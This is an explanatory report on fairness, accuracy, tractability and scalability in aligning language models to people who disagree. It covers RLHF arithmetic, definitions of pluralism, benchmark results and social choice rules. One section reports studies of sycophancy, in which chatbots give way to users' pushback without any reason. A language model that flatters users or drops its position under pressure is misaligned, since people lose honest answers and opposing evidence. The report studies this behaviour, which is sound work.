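# Trade-offs among fairness, accuracy, tractability and scalability in aligning foundation models

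## How one model comes to answer contested questions for many people

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses. Most of those relevant here are language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which take in text (a prompt) and write text in reply. After initial training on much of the internet, such a model can continue a text in almost any style and with almost any opinion found there. Alignment is further training that a developer uses to move the model's answers towards what people want or will accept.

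People want the same answer about the boiling point of water, but they want different answers about abortion, immigration or how to divide a city's budget, so "what people want" has no single meaning on those questions. A developer who takes this disagreement seriously tries to treat the people who disagree fairly, get both the facts and people's preferences right, use a procedure that a computer can finish, and still be able to afford it as the number of users and languages grows. Research on how compatible these aims are draws on machine learning and on social choice theory, the branch of economics and mathematics that studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

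### Where the models enter public debate

Most directly, people ask a chatbot political or moral questions, and the potential audience is very large. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September 2026. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying a Bloomberg report of 2 December, puts the number still above 1.2 billion, with more than 100 million people or business seats paying. Its timeline of OpenAI's announcements shows growth from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 400 million in February 2025 and 900 million a year later.

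Google's Gemini app has one billion users, according to a company statement in Associated Press' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, specifies that this is a monthly count. Meta AI also has about a billion monthly users, a figure that the political theorist Hélène Landemore cites in an essay excerpted by Gardels in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*. Adding these totals could count some people twice, since one person may use both products. The totals also don't separate questions about euthanasia from questions about recipes, so the audience for contested answers is some unknown fraction of these users.

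People who never open a chatbot may still read what a model wrote, because models also summarise news and search results. Google shows such summaries, called AI Overviews, in its search results and is now merging them with its conversational AI Mode and traditional search, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. People also use chatbots for search. OpenAI claims that ChatGPT handles about one search-like query for every five of Google's, though Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that the company has not explained the comparison. The marketing-data firm Ahrefs had estimated the share at about 12 per cent, using mid-2025 data.

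Models also draft statements for groups that disagree. Participants write down their views, and the model proposes a text that many of them might accept. So far, this use is much smaller in scale. Landemore wants to expand it into a worldwide consultation that could produce, within months, a first draft of what people want AI to do and never to do. Interviewing people on a large scale, at least, is already possible. She points out that in 2025 Anthropic had an AI interviewer question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages within a week.

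### From comparisons to a policy

All three uses rely on similar training, usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The account here follows *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), which analyses what RLHF does when users disagree. The model can be treated as a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt.

First, the developer collects pairwise comparisons. A rater sees a prompt with two answers and marks the one they prefer, but not how strongly they prefer it. Each rater may supply one comparison or many.

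Second, the developer fits a reward model, a function that gives each answer a score. The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry formula. If answer $x$ has score $r(x)$ and answer $y$ has score $r(y)$, then the probability that a rater prefers $x$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}.$$

The probability of winning depends only on the difference between the scores. A difference of 0 gives an even chance, while the higher-scored option wins 73 per cent of the time at a difference of 1 and 88 per cent at a difference of 2. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable, by maximising the sum of $\log P(\text{winner} \succ \text{loser})$ over all of them.

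The formula allows raters to contradict each other but treats the contradiction as noise. If 60 raters are sure they prefer $x$ and 40 are just as sure they prefer $y$, the fitted scores are those of a single person who wavers between the two and chooses $x$ six times in ten. Gölz and colleagues call this person a "mythical user".

Third, the developer trains the policy to produce answers with high scores, while a penalty holds it near the starting model, which researchers call the reference policy and write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The objective is

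$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] \; - \; \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average score of the answers that policy $\pi$ produces. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when $\pi$ matches the starting model and rises as $\pi$ puts more probability on answers that the starting model rarely gives. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is only roughly accurate on text unlike what raters have judged, so a policy trained only to maximize the score can produce strange answers that score well but that people dislike. Gölz and colleagues instead set a fixed limit on the divergence, and they show that the two versions are equivalent.

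For a given prompt the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}.$$

Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its score, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. The smaller $\lambda$ is, the more the scores change the probabilities.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative, fits the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the last formula in reverse to derive an answer's score from the ratio of its new probability to its old one. In the setting that Gölz and colleagues study, DPO is equivalent to RLHF, so the mythical user remains.

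A developer can replace many of the human comparisons with a written constitution. The developer writes principles, and a model produces the training signal by judging or rewriting answers according to them. Whose views count then depends largely on who writes the principles, and less on who rates answers.

According to Landemore, a small team inside Anthropic wrote the constitution for Claude that the company published in January 2026, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. In 2023, by contrast, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, drew principles from roughly 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. That model's output was less biased in some areas than the output of a model trained on principles written in-house. This is encouraging, but a thousand residents of one country are a narrow base for a product used nearly everywhere.

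### One question, one policy

Take the question of whether the law should let doctors help terminally ill adults to end their lives. Suppose there are two candidate answers, one that supports such a law with safeguards and one that opposes it, that 60 per cent of raters prefer the supporting answer, and that the starting model gives each answer half the time. (The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is what the formulas above yield.) The Bradley-Terry fit puts the supporting answer ahead by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The final policy then depends on the penalty:

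| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Share of supporting answers | Share of opposing answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

With a weight of 1, the policy happens to reproduce the split among raters, but with a weight of 0.1, the same comparisons produce a model that takes the majority's side almost every time. The raters' views are the same in both cases, and the difference between the first row and the last comes from a technical setting that the developer changed, perhaps for reasons unrelated to assisted dying.

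The policy cannot avoid the choice, because its probabilities add up to one and giving more to one answer leaves less for the others. A third answer, which lays out both cases and endorses neither, is often the best available, but somebody still has to decide which arguments it includes, in what order, and whether a religious objection gets as much room as a medical one. People who regard one side as plainly wrong will also see the even treatment as a concession to it. Refusing to answer also favors some people over others, since it leaves the existing law unquestioned.

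A single policy can give different users different answers, because it responds to its prompt. A user who mentions being a hospice nurse, or a Catholic, may get a different answer from a user who mentions neither, and some serious proposals build on this. But the developer must still choose how the model answers the many prompts that give no hint of the user's outlook, and which hints it should act on in the rest. Tailoring also carries a risk. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues warn in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that personalised and flattering conversations can harden the views that users already hold.

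If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users asked about assisted dying in a given week, 1.2 million people would receive an answer from the same source. If those users were split like the raters, a policy that gives the majority's answer would go against the views of 480,000 of them. The slant of a single policy does not average out, because it is the same in every conversation. A thousand newspaper columnists with the same total readership would make different choices about what to write, so their slants would partly offset one another.

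Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that when many people rely on similarly tuned models, the range of ideas expressed in public narrows, an effect they call belief homogenisation. They count this among the harms that alignment itself causes, since reward models, safety filters and constitutions all shape which viewpoints a model expresses. This can happen even if no single answer is false or offensive. Their working draft argues from a plausible mechanism, but how much public opinion has narrowed is a separate empirical question.

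Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, a long-running poll, across 88 countries. The models often held more extreme values than the average respondent, in some cases more secular or more individualist than any society in the survey, and they tended to show less moral diversity than the survey records. The comparison measures the models' answers and cannot settle whether users come to agree with them.

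The choice also gives power to whoever controls the training. *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power* (Peter, 2025) describes alignment as the step that determines which of the many opinions in the training data a model will reproduce and which it will suppress. The paper cites reports that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's own posts before answering some controversial questions. Peter also sees alignment as a remedy, because newer methods adjust only a small part of a model and cost far less than full training. A community, a government or an association of doctors could therefore realign an open model to its own norms. Peter concedes that such groups would still need the infrastructure to reach a large audience. Judging by the user numbers above, most people will probably keep asking the few models they already use.

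### The four goals

Fairness means that a model gives due weight to the views of people who disagree. It can do this by covering the range of reasonable views, by answering from a stated perspective on request, by giving each answer as often as the population does, or through the rule used to combine people's preferences. Accuracy means that the model's statements are true, that its confidence matches the evidence, and that the preferences learned in training match people's actual preferences. Tractability means that the computation and data a method needs grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem, for example as the square or cube of the number of items, rather than doubling with each added item. Scalability means that a method stays affordable and maintains its quality as people, groups, languages and uses are added.

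A definition of fairness must also specify a reference population, the people whose judgements decide whether the model counts as fair. In the example above, these were the raters, and raters in one country may not resemble users in another.

A method can be tractable without being scalable, or scalable without being tractable. Suppose a town collects 200 statements about its budget and wants a shortlist of ten, chosen so that as many residents as possible agree with at least one. There are about 22 quadrillion possible shortlists. Clever methods avoid checking them all in many cases, but no known method finds the best list in polynomial time for every case when the length of the shortlist grows with the rest of the problem. The exact problem is therefore intractable, as far as anyone knows. A simple heuristic is to pick the statement with the most supporters, then repeatedly add the one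 that covers the most remaining residents until there are ten. This takes at most 2,000 checks and always covers at least 63 per cent as many residents as the best list would. Doubling the number of residents only doubles the work. The town gives up the guarantee of the best list in exchange for a procedure it can use at almost any size.

Suppose a developer wants to know how satisfied each of fifty groups is with a model's answer on assisted dying, and requires a new rating from every user. This method is tractable because the developer only has to average the ratings in each group. But it does not scale. At thirty seconds a rating, 1.2 billion users would spend ten million hours rating this one answer, and they would have to spend the same time again on the next question or a revised answer to the same one.

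The standard pipeline is both tractable and scalable, which partly explains its popularity. For a fixed list of answers, fitting the Bradley-Terry model is a convex problem, so a computer can move steadily towards the best solution without getting stuck at a worse one. The ratings of a limited pool of people then serve everybody, so new users don't have to supply their own. The pipeline can do this because it fits one reward model to a mythical user who stands in for all the raters. Gölz and colleagues observe that when comparisons aren't labelled with the person who made them, and a person may have made only one, a developer cannot sort raters into groups and fit a separate reward model to each.

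## Pluralistic fairness in a model's answers

A reward model that represents a single imaginary user treats disagreement as noise, so a developer who wants to be fair to people who disagree needs a different target. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three such targets for a model's answers, and much later work has adopted its terms.

### Three definitions and one question

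Sorensen and colleagues first separate correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if evidence conclusively verifies it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. All the reasonable answers to a question $x$ make up its Overton window, $W(x)$. Political scientists use the same term for the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

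A model $M$ is Overton-pluralistic if its answer covers the whole window:

$$M(x) = W(x).$$

It is steerably pluralistic if a user can direct it to any perspective $a$ in a chosen set $A$ and the resulting answer, $M(x,a)$, is faithful to that perspective. It is distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a reference population $G$ does:

$$P_M(y \mid x) = P_G(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every answer } y.$$

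Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, apply all three to the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their hypothetical city, 50 per cent of people want a broad expansion, 30 per cent want an expansion with exemptions, and 20 per cent want to keep things as they are. Three very simple models would each pass one test and fail the other two:

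| What the model does | Overton | Steerable | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets out all three positions every time, even when the user asks for one perspective | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Argues from any perspective the user names, and otherwise always recommends broad expansion | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Recommends a single position each time, in the proportions 50, 30 and 20, and ignores requests for a perspective | Fail | Fail | Pass |

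Sorensen and colleagues concede that Overton and distributional pluralism may conflict. When each person holds one view and the Overton window contains several, they conflict by definition. A model that always sets out every view in the window gives an answer that no individual gave, so it cannot reproduce how a population's views are split. A model can avoid this by changing format, for example by giving single answers when a researcher uses it to simulate a survey and a full overview when somebody wants advice. A model that picks one position at random, even in the right proportions, is not much help to the person who wants advice.

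The right definition therefore depends on the use. In *LLMs' Pluralistic Compatibility*, Engelmann and Movva (2025) urge researchers to explain why pluralism matters in their intended application. They also distinguish pluralism in how developers build a model from pluralism in what it expresses. A company could consult widely and still produce a model that gives everyone the same one-sided answer.

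Equal approval concerns whether people on opposing sides approve of a model's answer to a similar degree. A related criterion, pairwise calibration, applies to a set of reward functions instead and requires them to reproduce the split among people.

### Whose judgements count

The percentages above describe a whole city. Shopkeepers on the affected streets, or people who cannot walk far, might split quite differently. Wu and Bodhwani therefore treat the reference population as a second choice, alongside the definition. It can be an aggregate population, a country or region, or a subgroup that shares a social or demographic attribute. A national average and an estimate for people over 65 are different targets, even if they come from the same survey. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population is for a general product such as ChatGPT, but leave the question open.

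Matching the aggregate doesn't guarantee a match with any group inside it. If the groups don't overlap and together include everyone, the aggregate is their weighted average:

$$P_H(y \mid x) = \sum_g w_g \, P_H(y \mid x, g),$$

where $P_H$ is the distribution of human answers and $w_g$ is the share of people in group $g$. Many different sets of group opinions produce the same average.

Wu and Bodhwani give a two-group example. The groups are equal in size, and members of one choose option A with probability 0.8, while members of the other choose it with probability 0.2. A model reverses them: it gives A with probability 0.2 when it answers for the first group and 0.8 when it answers for the second. Among people, the overall share for A is $(0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5$, and the model's share is also 0.5. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets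 of probabilities, is therefore zero for the population as a whole. For each group it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|0.8-0.2| + |0.2-0.8|\big) = 0.6.$$

To match each group's opinions, the model would have to change 60 per cent of its answers for that group. This hypothetical example proves that a model can make this mistake and still have a perfect aggregate score, but it doesn't show how often real models make it.

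Checking a model's answers against the views of every subgroup is difficult because smaller subgroups have fewer survey respondents. A simple random survey of 1,000 people measures an evenly split opinion to within about 3 percentage points. If only 50 of them belong to a subgroup, the margin for that subgroup grows to about 14 points, so an apparent error in the model may be sampling error in the survey.

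Wu and Bodhwani collected 70 works on pluralistic alignment and neighbouring subjects. Only 29 specified both a pluralistic objective and a reference population with human evidence behind it. Some tested several combinations, so the 29 papers account for 38 entries:

| Objective | Aggregate population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
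| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

Two of the three empty cells reflect a real gap. People with limited mobility disagree with each other about car-free streets, as do the people of any country, but no eligible paper tested whether a model covers the range of views within such a group. The empty cell for steering towards an aggregate population is weaker evidence of a gap, because a request to steer usually specifies a group or a value. The strict entry rules excluded 41 of the 70 works, so the counts are a poor guide to how much attention the field has given each problem.

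### Harmful, rare and caricatured views

Suppose 30 per cent of a town's residents think landlords should be free to turn away tenants of a certain religion. A distributionally pluralistic model would argue for this in three answers out of ten. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest limiting the distribution to reasonable answers. But their definition counts a view as reasonable if a significant swath of the population agrees with it, and 30 per cent is a significant swath. The developer would have to exclude the view through an additional restriction, such as a safety rule, which the definition allows but does not specify. The developer of a steerable model faces the same decision when choosing which perspectives users may request. Survey data cannot settle the case under any of the three definitions of pluralism, because somebody has to decide which popular views a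 model should not promote.

Covering a popular but badly supported view can also create false balance, the impression that two positions are equally strong when they are not. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, though they note that the language models of the time were bad at this.

The opposite worry is that a model will omit a view that few people hold. If a distributional model never expresses a view held by 1 per cent of people, and gives its share to a more popular one, its total variation distance from the human distribution is only 0.01. Yet 1 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users is 12 million people. Wu and Bodhwani make the same point with a view held by one person in ten, which a model can drop and still be only 0.1 away from the human distribution. Kullback-Leibler divergence, measured from the human distribution to the model's,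 is infinite in both cases, because the model gives zero probability to something people say. Whether the omission is trivial or disqualifying therefore depends on the metric, and Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting missing answers separately from the overall distance.

Under Overton pluralism, a rare view that falls inside the window can count as much as any other. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found six distinct views on gun control among Americans, and an answer's score depends heavily on how these are weighted. An answer that covered only the call for stricter laws (61 per cent support) and a mixed position (5 per cent) would score 0.33 with equal weights and about 0.66 with weights proportional to support. On a question with six views, leaving out one held by 1 per cent of people would lower the score by about 0.17 with equal weights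 and 0.01 with proportional weights.

Steerability helps the 1 per cent differently, by letting them ask for their own perspective. It does little for people who have never heard of that perspective and so don't know to ask for it.

Steering can also produce caricatures. Suppose 55 per cent of older people favour a policy and a model supports it 50 per cent of the time by default. When told to answer as an older person, the model supports it 90 per cent of the time. The label has changed the model's answers, but their distance from older people's real opinions has grown from 0.05 to 0.35. Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring this distance before and after steering, and counting a change as success only if it brings the answers closer to what the group says. They also want tests to include questions on which groups hardly differ, because a model that invents a difference there is relying on a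 stereotype. Sorensen and colleagues add that broad labels hide differences among the people they describe, and that attributes may need to be tested in combination.

### The narrowing after alignment

Sorensen and colleagues suspected in 2024 that ordinary alignment training was making models less distributionally pluralistic. Initial training teaches a model to predict text, which rewards it for giving answers about as often as they occur in that text. Training for high reward does not encourage the model to preserve those frequencies. In the assisted-dying example, such training with a weak penalty turned a modest majority into near-unanimity.

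To test the idea, the researchers compared models from three families before and after alignment: Meta's LLaMA and LLaMA 2, Google's Gemma, and OpenAI's GPT-3. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international opinion surveys, and from a 120-item personality test. The researchers measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between the distributions of each model's answers and people's answers, averaged over five prompts. This distance is zero when the distributions are identical and rises as they diverge.

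Alignment increased the distance in almost every comparison. For American opinion, it rose from 0.36 to 0.52 in Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 in the larger LLaMA 2 model. For GPT-3, it rose only from 0.40 to 0.42, and on the personality test it fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about the GPT-3 results because OpenAI no longer offered the original versions, and they couldn't confirm how the two available models were related. They also report a distance of 0.26 between Japanese and American opinion, so even before alignment, every model they tested was further from American opinion than Japanese people were.

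Multiple-choice surveys do not let a model present several views at once, so they can miss an effect of alignment that Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) found in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They compared the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 with its aligned chat version on open-ended questions, including 434 short questions on controversial topics, and drew five answers to each. On the controversial questions, the chat model's answers were about twice as similar to one another by word overlap as the original model's, and about eleven times as long. GPT-4 sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the original model's answers took one side, whereas the chat model's shifted markedly towards "both". The material that the chat model left out was usually unhelpful.

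On this evidence, alignment reduced one kind of pluralism and increased another, so the narrowing was partly a change in where variety appears. The result comes from small models judged by another model, and covering "both" sides is a low bar for a question with more than two.

### What newer models cover

Poole-Dayan and colleagues set a stricter standard with OvertonBench. They recruited 1,208 people to match the make-up of the US population and tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, on 60 contested questions. For each of three questions, participants wrote their own view, voted on statements by other participants, and rated how well each model's answer represented their perspective on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers used the votes to group people with similar views. They counted a model as covering a group's view if the group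 rated its answer at least 4 on average.

On average, the models covered 39 per cent of the views on a question. An imaginary model that satisfied only one group per question would cover 17 per cent, which implies around six views on a typical question. The real models therefore covered between two and three. Pooling the best of all eight models raised coverage to 69 per cent.

The results look worse when each view is weighted by its number of supporters. The average score was then 0.48. A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 did better than that. So models often failed to satisfy even the most common view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that large groups may give noisier ratings, which would make an average rating of 4 harder to reach and would explain part of the shortfall.

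Covering more views may also make a model look less neutral. On the seven models and 15 questions that OvertonBench shares with an earlier study of perceived political slant, models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). This is plausible because a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most views. But with only seven models, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about one time in three.

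Wu and Bodhwani pair coverage with validity, the share of the listed views that people really hold, because a model could raise its coverage by listing every view imaginable. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark that draws on structured debates and Reddit discussions, suggests that this is a real problem, since current models overestimated the number of viewpoints and misread passages in which a writer concedes a point. An answer can also mention every view but dwell on one, so *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) measures how prominent each theme is within the range of views. It also cites a 2026 study by Röttger and colleagues in which models from different providers leaned the same way on political topics, so switching to another provider's chatbot may not bring much variety.

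OvertonBench covers one country, whereas *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing. One answer leaned towards one pole of a value dimension, another towards the opposite pole, and a third towards neither. The main dimensions were secular versus traditional values, and self-expression versus "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security. The researchers gave the same requests to 21 models and had GPT-4o classify the replies.

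In English, nearly all the models' replies leaned secular and self-expressive, but only 41 per cent of people's preferences did. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. People's preferences clustered around the balanced answers, so the other 59 per cent probably includes many mild preferences. The classifier agreed with the human-made labels only 80 to 91 per cent of the time.

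The models could produce the missing answers when asked. In sets of four independent replies from a model, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 per cent of the time. When Zhang and colleagues asked for four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single prompt, this rose to 60 per cent, and for survival values it rose from 30 to 53 per cent. They used this method to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. Their result suggests that the narrowness is more in the models' default answers than in what they can produce. Neither this study nor OvertonBench compared models before and after alignment, so they show that aligned models remained narrow in 2025 but not that alignment was the cause.

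### A model that agrees with everyone

In the assisted-dying example, 60 per cent of users favour the law and 40 per cent oppose it. A model that agrees with every user who states a view will support the law in 60 per cent of its answers. Its answers match the population exactly, but no user sees an opposing argument. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that this is the main way current assistants fail at pluralism. Training on human approval makes a model sycophantic, meaning it tends to tell people what they want to hear, and a good score across the population can hide this.

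The objection is strongest against distributional pluralism. Overton pluralism, strictly applied, rules such a model out, because a question still has other reasonable answers after the user states a view. But a benchmark will miss the problem if none of its questions include the user's view. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) tested for it by splitting real crowd responses into separate claims and counting how many a model's answer covered. Coverage fell systematically once the prompt revealed what the user believed.

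Vishwarupe and colleagues tested how models respond when a user pushes back. They wrote 198 two-message conversations on health, money, civic life, relationships, work and disputed facts. The user first makes a claim and asks for guidance, then insists or complains without offering new evidence. Three outside annotators coded Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses to all 198 conversations and GPT-4o's responses to a subset of 100.

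| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (N=198) | GPT-4o (N=100) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the user after pressure | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Share of revisions that gave in without a reason | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| Share of revisions with a principled basis | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Average overall score, from 0 to 1 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The overall score multiplies three judgements, so a zero on any of them makes it zero: whether the reply marks a perspective as partial, whether it names the conflict with other views or evidence, and whether it holds firm or changes position for a reason. A simple average would give Claude a score of 0.34. Both models did best on disputed facts and worst on relationships, where there is usually no evidence to rely on.

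Several design choices push the results towards capitulation. In a third of the conversations the user is broadly right, as when an employee wants to document and report work outside their job description, so moving towards the user can be sensible. The second message never contains a new argument, so a model can get full marks for changing its mind only if it supplies the argument itself. Annotators also had to code a change as capitulation when its basis was unclear. This rule tends to raise the capitulation rate, although the paper calls that rate a lower bound.

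The sample is also small, the research team wrote the conversations to put models under stress, and newer models have since surpassed both. The team did not measure how well these two models cover the population's views. The test is decent evidence that the models yielded to pressure, but so far only argument supports the claim that they do so while covering those views broadly.

A model may be able to be pluralistic and still disagree with users. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a pluralistic training method, PlurPO, reduced sycophancy on all four datasets tested. One dataset pairs accounts of the same dispute from each side. PlurPO was the least likely of the methods to tell both narrators they were right, and it was about equally likely to blame both, so it had not simply become harsher.

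### Why older fairness criteria don't carry over

Researchers formally defined fairness long before chatbots, mostly for systems that make one kind of decision, such as whether to grant a loan. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) reviews these definitions and argues that none can make a general-purpose language model fair across all its uses.

The simplest approach is fairness through unawareness, which means leaving attributes such as gender out of the data. A lender can delete a column from a spreadsheet, but gender, religion and nationality appear throughout ordinary text, and models can infer them from the way people write. Deleting them would also damage the text. For example, a sentence saying that Alice had an easy trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal would not make sense without Portugal.

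Group fairness requires some statistic to be equal across groups, such as the share of applicants a system approves or the rate at which it wrongly rejects good ones. Measuring this requires a known population and a defined decision. A language model has neither, since people in many countries use the same model to screen CVs, write emails and ask about symptoms. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Lechner and others that no non-trivial model can be fair across all the populations it might serve. Removing an attribute such as gender everywhere doesn't solve the problem, because gender should not affect a loan decision but may be essential to a medical answer. Two systems that are fair separately can also be unfair when one feeds the other, as when a chatbot writes the prompts for an image generator.

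The argument is persuasive against certifying a model as fair in general, but it leaves other possibilities open. Anthis and colleagues say that they did not develop their claims mathematically, that nobody has quantified how far a model could satisfy these criteria in real use, and that new definitions designed for general-purpose systems might avoid the difficulties. They also see promise in the flexibility that causes these difficulties, since a model that follows instructions might one day apply the standard of fairness that suits each context.

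The three pluralisms are definitions of this newer kind. None of them requires the model to be unaware of who people are, and researchers can test them on open-ended text. They still need a reference population, so the difficulty that one model serves many populations at once remains. They allow a narrower claim, such as that a model covers most of the views Americans hold on gun control. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state the objective, the population, how they collected the judgements and the metric with each such claim. A developer would then have to gather new evidence for every further question and population.

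## Pluralistic fairness in combining preferences

Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism are tests of the answers a model gives. A developer who trains a model on people's preferences also has to merge those preferences into one policy using some rule, even if nobody chose the rule deliberately. Social choice theorists have compared such rules since the 1950s, and each rule reflects a different idea of how to treat people fairly.

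### What each rule picks

Suppose a model has to answer the question about assisted dying, and there are three candidate answers. Answer A argues for a broad law, answer B supports a narrow law with strict safeguards, and answer C sets out both cases and endorses neither. Users belong to three groups whose members value the answers alike, from 0 (worthless to them) to 1 (ideal). These are invented numbers:

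| Group | Share of users | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 51% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Y | 30% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Z | 19% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The majority winner is the answer that beats every other answer in a head-to-head vote. Group X prefers A to both alternatives, so A beats B and C by 51 to 49 each. The moral basis for this rule is political equality, meaning that each person has one vote, which counts the same however strongly they feel. But 49 per cent of users get an answer that is worthless to them, although choosing B would have left group X only 0.1 worse off.

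The Borda rule picks the answer that wins the largest share of its pairwise comparisons. B wins 49 per cent against A and 81 per cent against C, for an average of 65 per cent. A averages 51 per cent and C averages 34 per cent, so B wins. The rule favours compromise, since an answer that few people rank first can still do well if few people rank it last.

Average utility also favours B, which scores $0.51 \times 0.9 + 0.30 \times 1 + 0.19 \times 0.1 = 0.778$, compared with 0.51 for A and 0.398 for C. Averaging follows the utilitarian idea that everyone's satisfaction counts equally, so a strong preference outweighs a weak one. Borda and average utility agree here, but they can differ because Borda uses only the order in which people rank the answers, not how strongly they prefer them.

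Maximin picks the answer whose worst-served group fares best. The worst-served group gets 0 from A, 0.1 from B and 0.3 from C, so C wins. The philosopher John Rawls defended giving priority to the worst-off by imagining people who choose principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in it. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested this with 2,508 participants in five studies. People behind the veil more often chose principles for AI that put the worst-off first than people who knew their position did. Concern for fairness explained the difference better than attitudes to risk did. This is some evidence that giving priority to the worst-off appeals to people when they can't favour themselves, though maximin is an extreme version of it. Maximin doesn't take group size into account, so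 C would still win if group Z shrank to 1 per cent of users.

Because a policy assigns probabilities to answers, a developer can also apply maximin to mixtures of answers. A policy that gives B 20% of the time and C 80% of the time has an average value of 0.42 for each of groups X and Z, and 0.6 for group Y. Any single answer would leave at least one group below 0.42.

Maximal lotteries extend majority voting to mixtures of answers. Suppose two players each name an answer, and each player's payoff is the margin by which their answer beats the other's in a vote. A maximal lottery is a way of choosing answers at random that no opponent can beat on average. If there is a majority winner, the lottery always picks it, so here the result is A.

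Majority preferences can form a cycle, and one response is to choose the winner at random. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options, here called P, Q and R. P beats Q by 12 to 11, Q beats R by 13 to 10, and R beats P by 15 to 8. Three voting rules pick three different winners: Borda picks R, instant runoff picks P, and ranked pairs picks Q. The maximal lottery picks P, Q and R with probabilities 3/11, 7/11 and 1/11. Its moral rationale is that, on average, no majority should be able to object that it would have preferred a different mixture.

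The rule can change the policy abruptly, however. If 2 per cent of users moved from group X to group Y, B would beat both other answers, and the policy would switch from always giving A to always giving B. A simpler lottery avoids such jumps. The developer draws one user at random and gives that user's favourite answer, so A comes up 51 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 19 per cent. This lottery is a voting rule that implements distributional pluralism. It does little for group Z, which gets 0.125 on average, barely more than it would get if the policy always gave B.

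### Sharing out a longer reply

A reply can also contain more than one answer. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a small number of responses with a multi-winner voting rule, like those used to elect committees, and merging them into a list of typical answers. This allows proportional representation, in which each sufficiently large group that agrees gets a share of the chosen responses matching its size, so a majority cannot choose them all.

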